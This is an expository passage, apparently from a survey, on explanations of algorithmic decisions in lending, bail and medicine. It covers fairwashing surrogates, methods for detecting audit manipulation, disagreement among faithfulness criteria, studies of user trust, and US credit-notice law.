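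*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) gives an example of how a good system and a reasonable rule can lead to a bad decision. A hospital has a well-tested program that predicts chronic fatigue correctly for 95% of patients. It flags a man called Yaojun as high risk because he is vegan. The rule is reasonable, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause anaemia and fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so giving him iron tablets because of the prediction would be a bad decision.

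If Yaojun complained, the hospital might truthfully answer that its program is right 95% of the time. That would defend the program, but he is disputing its decision about him, and he has good evidence that this decision is among the 5% that are wrong. A decision can also be justified when the system is not, as when a lender with an indefensible rule refuses someone who could never have repaid the loan.

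Huang and Grote reserve "justification" for the use of a system as a whole. They point out that the burden of proof also differs. Developers and the organisations that use a system have to show that it is reliable, but a person who disputes a single decision usually has to find the error herself.

### A good reason that did not drive the decision

Fleisher defended surrogates as idealizations but is stricter about moral reasons. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that it refused her because her income was too low and she might default. Fleisher says that this must be the reason that drove the decision, and that she must be able to understand it. If the lender refused her for something else, it has not given her the explanation she is owed, even if low income would have been a good reason.

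Fleisher draws on the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, who asks what people need from institutions that have power over them and they can't avoid. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh 2022) begins with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest and execute a man who never learns what he is accused of. He can neither follow the rules nor show that someone has misapplied them. Vredenburgh also gives a real example from Washington, D.C., which introduced a program in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers. Teachers lost their jobs and couldn't find anyone to explain why. One of their colleagues asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain.

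Vredenburgh says people have an interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to make their interests known, plan around the rules and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. She concludes that they have a right to both a normative explanation, which gives the reasons in favour of a rule or decision, and a causal explanation, which describes what produced it. People need the causal explanation because they can't plan around a rule that nobody applies, or correct a mistake in it.

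Muralidharan and Savulescu could partly meet Fleisher's demand. A bank whose program ignored an applicant's debts could still cite them truthfully by saying, "Our program works in a way we can't explain, but our loan officer has checked your file and thinks your debts justify the refusal." This might be enough for many everyday decisions.

A program's use of a forbidden ground would not be enough to show that an applicant lost something she was entitled to. Suppose a lender refuses everyone in group B, including an applicant who is bankrupt and has no income, whom any sensible lender would have refused. Defenders of justification can say that she lost nothing she was entitled to, and still condemn the lender's rule for what it does to other people in B. That seems right, except that she would have a complaint if the lender approved bankrupt applicants from group A.

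Sam's case is harder for them. A sensible bank could approve or refuse someone with a score of 680, and Sam's race settled which decision he got. His credit score justifies refusing him, but it can't explain why the bank refused him and approved a white applicant with the same score. Many decisions about loans and jobs are like this. The more discretion the standards allow, the easier it is to find a respectable reason for a decision made on forbidden grounds.

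The justification view's case against a surrogate that hides race depends on how the lender uses the surrogate. If the lender presents it as an explanation, all these writers can object that it is false. Muralidharan and Savulescu don't count a method as explaining anything if it misreports how a program reached its output, and Babic and colleagues say that an account is a worse justification to the extent that it misleads. If the lender presents "refuse if south" only as a justification, these writers can object that living in the south is not in itself a good reason to refuse anyone.

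They have more trouble with a surrogate that provides a good reason. The lender in the earlier example refuses everyone who has missed a payment and everyone in group C, but its surrogate includes only missed payments. An audit would find the 10 people in C whom the lender refused despite their clean records. But if everyone in C had missed a payment, the stated reason would be sound and would fit every case. Muralidharan and Savulescu could then object only if no person was applying the stated rule. Fleisher can object in any case, because the lender's program would have refused the people in C whatever their records, yet the lender told them it refused them for missed payments.

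### What it takes to dispute a decision

Huang and Grote ask what information would let an ordinary person demand that an organisation reverse or review a decision. The information has to show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, but it doesn't have to prove that the decision was wrong.

The main example is Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder. Employers rejected him for low-skilled jobs after a program took account of his personality test. To build a case, he needed to know that he would have got an interview if he had done better on the test. He also had to show that he did badly because of his condition, and that his condition didn't affect his work. In other cases a single fact might be enough, such as "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview".

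This conflicts with Muralidharan and Savulescu's claim that how a program reached its output is irrelevant to a dispute. Sam could not use their method by himself, because it requires comparing his case with other people's, and he can't see the bank's records. But he could ask the bank to run his application again with only his race changed. His score of 680 is above the threshold for white applicants, so the program would approve him. He would then have good grounds for a complaint without seeing anyone else's file or the program's inner workings.

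A bank is unlikely to volunteer this result when it can truthfully tell Sam that a score of 720 would have got him the loan. Huang and Grote note that many such statements are usually true, and that an organisation can choose the ones that suit it. They think a person should be able to complain about any that involves a forbidden feature such as race, even if that feature was not the main reason for the decision and even if some smaller change would also have reversed it.

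They therefore propose that people should be able to choose the changes and submit several, since one may not be enough. A program might still reject a Black woman if only her race or only her sex changed, but accept her if both did. With five yes-or-no features that an employer may not use, there are 31 combinations to test, and with ten there are 1,023. Changing the entry for race will reveal nothing if the program relies on a proxy such as postcode. Organisations may also need to limit the number of tests, because someone with enough answers could copy the program or infer private information about other people.

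Some mistakes are easier to find in other ways. Huang and Grote describe Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her debts. She might discover this if the bank happened to tell her what level of debt it would have accepted, but showing her the record and asking whether it is correct would be much simpler. Other mistakes take expertise to recognise. Yaojun would need to know how diet, iron and thalassemia are related before he could see what was wrong with his prediction. Huang and Grote take up Vredenburgh's suggestion of caseworkers who would help people decide what to test and how to interpret the answers.

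They assume for simplicity that the program makes the decision alone, whereas Muralidharan and Savulescu assume that a person makes it with the program's advice. If a banker makes the final decision, Sam needs to know both how the program would have treated him if he were white and what she did with its recommendation. She may have corrected the program's bias, or she may have accepted its advice because the argument about his credit score sounded reasonable.

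## Whether fair-looking surrogates can be built and detected

A surrogate can leave out the real basis for a model's decisions by accident, but a developer can also search for a surrogate that looks fair. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) tested how well such a search works. They imagined a company whose customers complain of discrimination and ask it to explain the decisions it made about them. The company replies with a short list of rules that imitates its model but has a smaller demographic parity gap.

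The researchers used two datasets in the experiment. Adult Income covers 32,561 people from the 1994 US census and is used to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. ProPublica Recidivism covers 6,167 people in Florida and is used to predict who would reoffend within two years. For each dataset, the researchers trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, as the black box. They then used a modified version of CORELS to look for short rule lists that agreed with the forest and had a small gap. They chose the list with the highest fidelity among those with at most half the forest's gap.

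| | Adult Income | ProPublica Recidivism |
|---|---|---|
| Forest's parity gap | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Surrogate's parity gap | 0.058 | 0.080 |
| Surrogate's fidelity | 0.908 | 0.748 |
| Sensitive feature | sex | race |
| Its importance in the forest | 2nd | 5th |
| Its importance in the surrogate | last | 13th |

The last two rows come from FairML, a program that estimates how much a model's output depends on each feature. They are the best evidence that the surrogates misrepresented what the forests' predictions were based on. If FairML's ranking is right, sex was one of the features that most affected the census forest's output, but it affected the surrogate's output less than any other feature did.

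The fidelity figures are less impressive. A fidelity of 0.748 means that the surrogate gives a different answer from the forest for about one person in four. A surrogate that refuses everyone has no gap, and its fidelity is the share of people the forest refuses. Aïvodji and colleagues don't report that share, but a later study of the census data allows a rough estimate. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, trained a simpler model that predicted high incomes for women at 24% of the rate for men. If the forest had the same ratio, a gap of 0.13 would mean that it approved about 17% of men and 4% of women. A surrogate that refused everyone would then have a fidelity of 0.87 to 0.89, assuming that men made up between half and two-thirds of the group. On that estimate, the census surrogate's fidelity was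 only one to four percentage points higher than that of refusing everyone.

There is no comparable estimate for the Florida data. A rule that gives everybody the forest's more common prediction must agree with the forest at least half the time, so an agreement rate of 0.748 is at most about halfway from that rule's rate to perfect agreement.

The surrogate differed from the forest on 9.2% of people. By the limit derived earlier, cutting the census gap from 0.13 to 0.058 required differing on at most 3.6%, so most of the disagreement had another cause. Much of that probably came from keeping the list short, so a more flexible surrogate might hide as much disparity and match the forest better.

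Aïvodji and colleagues also looked for explanations of single decisions. They took 2,634 women whom the census forest had turned down and 285 Black defendants whom the other forest had rated as likely to reoffend. In each case, the forest's decisions had a parity gap of more than 5 points among the people most similar to that person. For each woman, they found a rule list that agreed with the forest about her and had no gap among those similar people. For each defendant, they found one with at most half the forest's gap.

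The result for the women is easy to achieve, though it sounds alarming. If the forest refused a woman, the list "Refuse everyone like her" agrees with the forest about her and has no gap. It would get a perfect score on both measures, but a reader would learn nothing from it. As the researchers gave more weight to a small gap, the share of women for whom the search found a list that agreed with the forest rose from 92.9% to 100%. We would expect this rise if the search were increasingly returning lists that refuse nearly everyone.

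### New people and new models

A follow-up paper, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), provides better evidence. It adds data on a Portuguese bank's marketing calls and on credit-card users in Taiwan, and covers four kinds of black box, three kinds of surrogate and four measures of fairness. Logistic-regression surrogates with less than half the black box's gap had fidelity above 92% on the census data, 96% on the marketing data, 81% on the Florida data and 90% on the credit-card data. Requiring a smaller gap reduced fidelity only slightly compared with fitting the surrogate in the ordinary way.

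Some of these results are stronger evidence than others. On the credit-card data, the black boxes had parity gaps of only 2 or 3 points, so there was little disparity to hide. On the Florida data, the gaps were 24 to 28 points, and the surrogates hid at least 12 of those points while disagreeing with the black box on fewer than one person in five. By the same rough estimate as before, the census surrogates scored at least about five points higher than a rule that refuses everyone.

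Aïvodji and colleagues tested whether an auditor could detect a surrogate made to satisfy one group of complainants by applying it to people the developer had not used. The balance between fidelity and fairness stayed about the same, and they concluded that a drop in fidelity would expose only a minority of the manipulated surrogates. But both groups came from the same data. A surrogate that relies on a proxy could still fail badly in another city, as "refuse if south" does once people's addresses no longer match their groups.

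Companies often update their models, so the study also tested whether a surrogate made for one black box would suit another. In one case, a surrogate matched a neural network on 95% of people in the census data and three other kinds of model on 93% to 95%. This isn't surprising, because black boxes trained on the same data tend to agree. The example also involved very little fairwashing, since the surrogate only had to reduce the gap from about 6 points in the black boxes to 5, using a gap that counts only people who earned $50,000 or less. Some other combinations did not transfer at all.

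### Comparing the surrogate with the decisions

The simplest check is to calculate the gap between groups in the black box's decisions and compare it with the gap in the surrogate's. No new method is needed, but the checker must have the black box's decisions and know which group each person belongs to. The comparison can show that the surrogate understates the disparity, but not why, or what the black box bases its decisions on.

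Aïvodji and colleagues suggest measuring how widely the gap can vary among surrogates of similar fidelity. They did this for fidelities from 70% to 98% and found a wider range on the census data than on the Florida data. If surrogates with 95% fidelity can show anything from no gap to a large one, readers should give little weight to the gap of the one surrogate the company published. A narrow range around the black box's own gap would be reassuring.

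This method measures how much freedom a developer had, but not whether she used it. The range also depends on which kinds of surrogate the auditor considers, since decision trees may allow gaps that linear models don't. Outsiders can't calculate the range if the company releases only its surrogate, because they need the black box's decisions to measure fidelity. If they have those decisions and know each person's group, they can measure the real gap directly. So the range is most useful as a warning to regulators considering a surrogate as evidence of fairness.

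A surrogate that understates the gap may still be honest. In 2022 Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, in *Washing The Unwashable*, proved that imperfect surrogates tend to do this even when they treat both groups alike. Let h be the share of the black box's approvals that the surrogate also approves, and m the share of its refusals that the surrogate approves by mistake. If the black box approves a share r of a group, the surrogate approves

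h · r + m · (1 − r).

When h and m are the same in both groups, subtracting one group's approval rate from the other's gives

gap(s) = (h − m) · gap(b).

For example, if h is 0.9 and m is 0.05, a 20-point gap in the black box shrinks to 17 points in the surrogate. Only a surrogate with no errors, or one with uneven errors, can avoid shrinking the gap.

A surrogate chosen for its small gap should have uneven errors, because it has to approve too many people in one group or too few in the other. Shamsabadi and colleagues therefore compare the pattern of errors in the two groups using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two patterns are identical and grows as they become more different. They report that the divergence could differ by more than 0.6 between an honest surrogate and a manipulated one. An auditor can calculate it from the complainants' records, the decisions they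 received and the surrogate, without access to the black box.

The test would catch some surrogates that overall fidelity misses, such as the earlier one whose errors all concerned group C. Uneven errors show that a surrogate serves one group worse, but they don't prove that anyone intended to deceive, because an ordinary preference for short rules could also produce such a surrogate.

Shamsabadi and colleagues also considered a company that knows about the test and tries to pass it. They found that it could pass only with surrogates whose gaps were above 10 points, which they say would defeat the purpose. But that depends on the size of the real gap. In the 2021 study, black boxes trained on the census data had gaps of 16 or 17 points, so a surrogate with a gap of 11 would still hide about a third of the disparity.

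None of these comparisons can detect a surrogate that makes the right decisions for the wrong reason, as "refuse if south" does when everyone lives in their own group's district.

### Changing the sensitive feature

An auditor has to experiment on the black box to find out which grounds it uses. In the segregated city, a single test that changed only an applicant's group would show that the model uses group as a ground and that the surrogate is unfaithful.

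A test that finds nothing proves much less. The black box may use a proxy, or the applicant may also have been unacceptable for another reason. Auditors can reduce the second problem by testing many applicants, including some with otherwise strong applications. LIME and SHAP are less dependable for probing the black box, because someone can build a model that causes them to produce misleading explanations.

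A positive result also doesn't settle what to do about it. In *From Explaining to Diagnosing*, Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh distinguish bias that comes from a system's data or design from bias that accurately reflects an unequal society. They discuss a program that the Austrian employment service designed to predict whether job seekers would find work. Being a woman, having care responsibilities and having citizenship from outside Europe each lowered a person's predicted chances. Changing the entry for sex would reveal that sex was a ground for the prediction, but not whether the program had misjudged women's chances or correctly estimated chances that discrimination had lowered.

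In the first case, the agency could correct the program. In the second, it could have accurate predictions and still use them unfairly. The service planned to give support only to people whose chances were between 25% and 66%, so a woman with a low prediction could go without the help she needed. Fahimi and colleagues argue that this kind of inequality requires action outside the program. An account of the program's grounds is useful for either remedy, but the agency can't determine from it which one it needs.

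### When the company supplies the answers

All these methods assume that the auditor sees the black box's real decisions. If a regulator makes a lender provide a channel for test applications, the lender could answer them with a fairer model than the one it uses for customers. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that if these answers meet the fairness standard, an auditor who has no other information can't detect the substitution. Changing an applicant's race wouldn't help, because the auditor would still be testing the substitute.

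They propose comparing the answers with a second source that the company doesn't control, such as the decisions ordinary users receive. They cite researchers who compared TikTok's official data service with its public site during the 2024 European elections and found significant discrepancies. The discrepancies may not have been deliberate, but nobody could have found them using the official service alone.

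If the auditor can match the two sources exactly, and the model always gives the same answer to the same application, one contradiction is enough evidence of manipulation. Usually the match is imperfect. The audit channel may record an applicant's sex while the public form asks only for her name, so the auditor has to guess. In the study's simulation, guessing sex from the last letter of French first names was right 94.2% of the time. An honest company would therefore produce about 7 apparent contradictions in 127 comparisons, and seldom more than 12, so an auditor can treat a count above 12 as evidence of manipulation.

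The simulated company's model approved women at 24% of the rate for men, while the standard required at least 80%. To meet the standard, the company changed 32% of women's refusals to approvals in the audit channel. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues report that the auditor detected this 70% of the time when she used 127 of her 750 queries for comparisons, and every time when she used about 340.

(These figures need some caution. The study's own formula gives about 43 expected contradictions in 127 comparisons, which would make detection nearly certain rather than 70% likely. Its formula for the smallest manipulation that can fool an auditor also gives a negative number when the standard is 80%. The case for a second source doesn't depend on either formula.)

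The comparison works only if the auditor can estimate her own matching errors without relying on the company, which could otherwise make her expect more errors and pass off its manipulation as noise. The company must also be unable to recognise her when she poses as an ordinary customer. If the company passes under these conditions, she has good evidence that it gave her the real model's answers, but she doesn't yet know whether its explanations are faithful. The method also isn't much use against a lender that openly publishes a surrogate with a fidelity of 0.95, because everyone already expects the surrogate to contradict some real decisions.

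A company could also answer honestly during the audit and change its model afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much the parity gap could then grow. They assume that the new model must repeat the audited decisions but can treat everyone else differently. The people who matter are those whose decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap, meaning people it refused in the favoured group and people it approved in the other. If there are N of them, the auditor checks B people, and the larger group has s members, then the company can always increase the gap by at least

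(N − B) / s,

or by zero if B is larger than N.

Suppose each group has 500 applicants and the model approves half of each, so N is 500. If the auditor checks 100 people, chosen as well as possible, the gap could still rise from zero to (500 − 100) / 500, or 80 percentage points. To rule out any increase, she would have to check 500 people, half of all the applicants.

Checking the 100 people who best protect against a later change would give a misleading picture of the model, because they would all be refused applicants from one group or approved applicants from the other. If the auditor instead checks 50 people from each group and wants her sample to show the true gap to within 5 points, the gap could later rise by 89.5 points under Verma and colleagues' formula for this case. A sample that measures the current gap more accurately can therefore offer less protection against a later change.

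These are worst cases because they assume a company that can produce any pattern of decisions it likes, including a model that memorises the audited people. When Verma and colleagues tried logistic regression and neural networks on real data, the gap grew by less than the formula allows. It grew less when they checked more people, and when they chose people whose decisions would be easiest to reverse instead of choosing at random. The formula also covers only a single audit, and a regulator who kept collecting real decisions after approving the model might notice the change.

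Access to the model itself would solve some of these problems. An auditor with her own copy could test as many applicants as she liked without the company seeing which ones. She could also check whether race is among the inputs, although she might still struggle to find proxies for it in a large network. But she would need to know that the company used the same model on customers and hadn't replaced it since. Cryptographic methods could let a company prove facts about its model without revealing it. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues say that these methods offer stronger guarantees than their own, but that current regulation doesn't support them.

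### Disagreement about what counts as faithful

Even an auditor with the right model and unlimited tests has to decide what counts as a faithful explanation. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The paper discusses explanations of single decisions that either score each feature or pick out a few features as the reasons.

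One criterion, sufficiency, asks whether the chosen features would support the decision by themselves. Another, comprehensiveness, asks whether the support disappears without them. Imagine a lender that refuses anyone in group B who has missed a payment, and also anyone with a low income and heavy debts. An applicant fits both descriptions. The lender could offer her either of two explanations:

- "You have a low income and heavy debts." These would have been enough for a refusal, so the explanation is sufficient. But the lender would still have refused her without them, so it isn't comprehensive.
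- "You are in group B and have a low income." Take both away and neither rule applies, so the explanation is comprehensive. But these two features alone would not have led to a refusal, so it isn't sufficient.

Every feature in both explanations was used in one of the lender's rules. A lender that could choose its own test would prefer sufficiency, because it could then get a perfect score without mentioning group B.

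A third criterion, infidelity, applies to explanations that give each feature a score. It tests whether those scores predict how the model's output changes when the inputs change:

infidelity = average of (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])².

Here x is the applicant's data, I is a change to it, s is the strength of the model's support for its decision, and φ is the list of scores. A lower value is better. The result depends on which changes the auditor tries, and an explanation can do well on small changes and badly on large ones. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these three criteria can disagree. They compare eight criteria in all, which differ in which altered cases they consider, which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how they combine the results.

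Shanklin and colleagues argue that the dispute arises because a list of features is ambiguous, not because the meaning of faithfulness is in question. Faithfulness always requires that a claim about the model be accurate. But "low income and heavy debts" could mean "these were enough to refuse you" or "we would have approved you without these", and in the example only the first is true. An auditor must therefore decide what the explanation is for before testing it. To find out whether the lender discriminates, she should ask for every rule that applied to the applicant, or test the effect of group membership on people to whom the other rule doesn't apply.

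Their main example is a method that researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons to give people who are refused credit. The method compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, divides the difference in their scores among groups of related features, and reports the groups with the largest shares. An applicant compared with someone who barely qualified may get different reasons from one compared with an excellent borrower. Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the approval threshold, since the applicant wants to know why she fell short of it.

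It is less clear how to treat features that act together. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5, each independently. A method that splits the 4 points equally gives the first two features 2 each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and recent applications. But correcting either of the first two features would have lowered her score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed ones. If the record of her credit use is wrong, the notice gives her no reason to check it.

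Ranking features by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case but fail when either of two faults is enough to add the same penalty. Correcting only one would leave the penalty in place, so both would rank as irrelevant.

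## Whether people trust a model more when race and sex are left out

A misleading surrogate does harm only if people believe it. Lakkaraju and Bastani, who proved that such surrogates can exist, tested whether people would believe one on 47 law students, who all said they knew at least something about how American judges decide on bail. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go free until the trial. The judge should release only people who seem unlikely to flee or commit another crime, so a program that predicts these risks could be useful.

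The researchers showed the students the 37 features in a set of court records and asked which ones a program should use and which it should leave out. The students' top choices to leave out were race and gender, and their top choices to use were earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a program that did the opposite. One of its rules labels a Black man risky if he doesn't pay rent. The program was correct for 83% of the defendants held back for testing. It consisted of readable if-then rules, so the researchers could also find out what people thought of it when they knew the real grounds for its decisions.

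Next they fitted three surrogates to the program. They showed each of 41 students either the program itself or one of the surrogates, chosen at random, and asked for a yes or no on whether the student would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it. They had told all the students that the explanations were correlational, not causal.

| What students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
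|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program itself | shown | absent | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate | shown | shown | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate | absent | absent | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate | absent | shown | 98.2% | 88% |

The fidelities are too similar to explain such large differences in trust. The students' written reasons also suggest that they decided mainly by whether race and gender appeared.

### What ten people per group can show

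Lakkaraju and Bastani report only percentages, which fit 1 student out of 11, 1 out of 10, 7 out of 10 and 8 out of 9. That makes 40 students instead of 41, but 8 out of 9 also fits the paper's claim that the last surrogate made trust 9.8 times as likely. By these counts, 2 of the 21 students who saw race and gender trusted the model, against 15 of the 19 who didn't. If the explanations had made no difference, the chance of a split this lopsided would be about 1 in 100,000.

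The study shows that leaving out race and gender raised trust, but its groups were too small to show by how much. In the group where 7 out of 10 people trusted the model, the true share could plausibly be anything from 35% to 93%. Lakkaraju and Bastani think the approved features probably account for the further rise from 70% to 88%. They may be right, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in three.

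The design probably made the contrast bigger than it would be in ordinary life. The program relied on the features these students had said it should avoid, so they would be expected to reject it when they saw its rules. Naming the forbidden features may also have prompted them to look for race and gender later. People might not reject a real black box so firmly if they learned that it used race slightly, among dozens of other features. The students also weren't judges, and a bad choice had no consequences for them or anyone else. A single yes-or-no question doesn't show whether a student doubted the program's accuracy or its fairness, although the written reasons help with this.

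A more serious gap is that every student saw some account of the program. Without a group that saw none, we can't tell whether the misleading surrogates persuaded people to trust the program more than they otherwise would have, or only kept them from learning something that would have put them off. Either way, they might approve a program they would reject if they knew what its decisions were based on.

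The warning about correlation didn't prevent the effect. But it was rather technical, and even a careful reader might not take it to mean "this program may use race although the explanation doesn't mention it". Lakkaraju and Bastani didn't test a plainer warning. Since everyone got the same one, the study also can't show whether it made people more cautious.

In a follow-up, the remaining six of the 47 students could explore the program with an interactive tool. If they asked how it made predictions for defendants of different races, for example, the tool would show them rules sorted by race. Only one of the six trusted the program. Lakkaraju and Bastani suggest interactive explanations as a remedy, but with a sample of six, the true share of people who would trust the program could be anywhere from under 1% to 64%. Students who saw race and gender in an ordinary surrogate trusted the program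 about as rarely, so the tool may have helped only because it showed them race. A company that wanted to hide its use of race would be unlikely to offer such a tool.

### Proxies and features in plain view

A larger experiment tested the effect of replacing a sensitive feature with a proxy. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 350 people to predict whether applicants for small loans would repay on time. Participants saw a model's prediction for each applicant, and some also saw a bar chart of how much each feature had contributed. The features included gender in one version and, in the other, the applicant's university, which was sometimes a women's college. In both versions the model favoured men, predicting that 60% of them and 40% of women would repay on time.

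The bar charts were faithful, because the model was a simple formula and the researchers drew the charts from its weights. When gender was one of the bars, the charts helped people notice that the model was unfair, but they made no significant difference when university was shown instead. This supports the main result of the bail study, with many more participants and no deception. If people look for a sensitive feature by name, an explanation that lists a proxy instead can reassure them, even when the model did use the proxy.

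But participants who saw the charts accepted fewer women than those who didn't, even in the version where the charts made them more aware of the bias. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations may help people rationalize unfair predictions instead of challenging them. The bail study measured only whether students would trust the program, so we can't infer from it how they would have treated defendants while using the program.

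Halfway through, the researchers told participants that the model had accepted women at about 65% of the rate for men. They also showed some participants in the university version which universities were associated with women. People given both facts rated the model as less fair. Disclosure led to fairer decisions among people who had the charts, but not significantly fairer ones among those who didn't. A company that publishes a surrogate could easily add its real model's approval rates, and this experiment suggests that might help, particularly if the company also identified the proxies.

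People can also see the sensitive feature and still miss how much it matters. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) surveyed 818 people, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Participants saw charts explaining a model that recommended loans to 24% of men and 1.4% of women, and sex was always among the features. The better people understood the charts, the less they trusted the model, apparently because they were more likely to notice its bias.

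The researchers then compared two designs of the same chart, one meant to make the bias harder to notice and one meant to make it easier. The first design raised trust by a fifth of a standard deviation compared with the second. If trust scores follow a bell curve, someone who saw the first design would trust the model more than someone who saw the second about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Replacing the biased model with a fairer one raised trust about twice as much. Chart design therefore seems to affect trust much less than leaving out features did in the bail study, though the two studies measured trust differently.

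Some participants called even the fairer model discriminatory because sex and age were among its inputs. A company that honestly lists such inputs may therefore lose trust over a feature that barely affects its decisions. Participants also trusted the model considerably more when they expected it to lend to them.

### Reading too much into an explanation

Because the surrogate didn't mention race, the students who trusted the bail program seem to have concluded that the program didn't use it. Xuan, Small and colleagues found in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* that people often draw conclusions an explanation doesn't support, even when the explanation is accurate. They showed 200 people in Britain explanations of models that predicted the risk of a chronic disease. The models were simple enough that the researchers could be certain the explanations were faithful.

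For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement but not the other. For example, a bar chart showed how important each medical measurement was to the model overall, but not whether a higher value raised or lowered the predicted risk. One statement was that a higher body mass index and more insulin would increase the predicted risk, so the correct answer was "impossible to infer".

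People understood the information in the explanations fairly well. They were right 85% of the time about a graph of how the prediction changed with two measurements, and 68% of the time about the bar chart. They were much worse at recognising what was missing. Their best result was 39%, for explanations that described a change that would have reversed the prediction, compared with 33% for guessing at random among three answers. People who wrongly thought an explanation answered the question were more confident than those who saw that it didn't. People who understood the stated information better were not significantly better at spotting the gaps.

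These figures may exaggerate the problem, because people taking a quiz tend to expect each question to have an answer. "Impossible to infer" was also the right answer to every question about missing information and never to the others, so people who were simply reluctant to choose it would seem to be over-reading. The study also didn't measure trust or leave out a sensitive feature. But it adds to the bail study by giving a reason to think that misreading an omission is a common mistake, not one limited to law students or to surrogates designed to mislead.

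### Whether any explanation raises trust

People may trust a model more whenever they get an explanation, whatever it contains. Researchers test this with placebic explanations, which look like reasons but contain no useful information. *Beyond Satisfaction*, a 2025 paper, reviews several of these experiments. In one, empty explanations changed people's trust in a system that recommends healthy choices as much as real ones did. In another, empty explanations increased trust only when people thought they came from a human. In a third, empty explanations made human moderators seem less biased, but not AI moderators.

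How much attention people pay may explain some of this. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) cites a 1978 study by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, in which uninformative reasons stopped working when the stakes were higher, while informative ones still worked. A judge deciding whether to jail someone might therefore be harder to fool than someone filling in an online survey. But attention helps only if the reader can see that something is wrong, and a surrogate can look informative even when it leaves out race.

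The closest recent test of irrelevant information used a model as discriminatory as the bail program. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built one that predicted that Black men would fail the American bar exam and everyone else would pass. Its accuracy was 93.7%, lower than the 94.8% it would have achieved by predicting that everyone would pass. All 83 participants saw eight candidates' profiles and the model's predictions. Some also saw accuracy figures, and others saw those figures plus graphs of the candidate's features and descriptions of similar candidates. All the added information was true, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender.

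People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, against 69.5% for the others. Their average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 for people who got no additional information. No one worked out exactly what the model was doing. The results on fairness were much weaker, even though the paper presents added information as reducing perceptions of bias. The groups differed significantly on only one of four questions, which asked whether the model was fair across races. With four independent questions, at least one result that strong would appear by chance about 13% of the time. But the average answer to all four questions shifted towards rating the model as fairer, so a larger study might find a real effect.

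Other experiments have found small effects or none. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), adding a rule-based explanation raised average trust from 56.4 to 59.9, less than half a standard deviation. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) reports that explanations didn't increase people's stated trust in any condition. They lowered it for a classifier that was right 97% of the time and made no difference for one that was right 3% of the time. This result is only limited reassurance about surrogates that hide discrimination, because people can easily see that a classifier is nearly always wrong, but discrimination is harder to notice from a handful of cases.

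These mixed results make it unlikely that the bail study only measured a general liking for explanations. All three of its surrogates explained the program, yet trust was as low with the one that showed race and gender as with the program's own rules. There is good evidence that leaving race and gender out can mislead people, but the size of the effect outside an experiment is unknown. A better test would give working judges or loan officers either no explanation, a surrogate without race, or the same surrogate with the real model's approval rates for each group. It would record their decisions as well as their stated trust in the model.

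## What the law requires of stated reasons

Suppose the lender that requires an income of $30,000 from one group and $50,000 from the other applies the higher threshold to women. The lender builds a surrogate without data on sex and gets the rule "refuse anyone who earns under $50,000 and has been in the same job for less than two years". The rule matches most of the program's decisions because many of the women who apply have recently returned to work. One of them earns $40,000 and started her job a year ago. The lender refuses her and takes its reasons from the surrogate, telling her that her income is too low and that she hasn't been in her job long enough.

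The applicant's income is a real reason for the refusal, since the program would have approved her at $50,000. Her time in the job didn't affect the decision, so the program will refuse her again if she stays another year on the same pay. The lender hasn't mentioned her sex, although the program would have approved a man with the same income.

Some laws require a lender to state the actual reason for a decision. Others forbid basing a decision on certain reasons, whatever the lender states. Neither kind usually requires the reason to be sensible.

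### Refusals of credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids American lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Since Congress amended it in 1976, lenders have also had to tell rejected applicants the reason. A false reason defeats both of the purposes that Shanklin and colleagues attribute to Congress. Congress expected that lenders who had to explain themselves would discriminate less, and it wanted applicants to learn where they fell short and to correct mistakes.

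Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give specific reasons and to indicate the principal ones. "You did not reach our qualifying score" isn't enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the regulation, publishes an official commentary on it. Under its *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender with a scoring system can name only factors the system scored, and it can't leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The commentary also requires the lender to give the actual reasons even if the applicant can't see how a factor, such as the age of a car, relates to repaying a loan.

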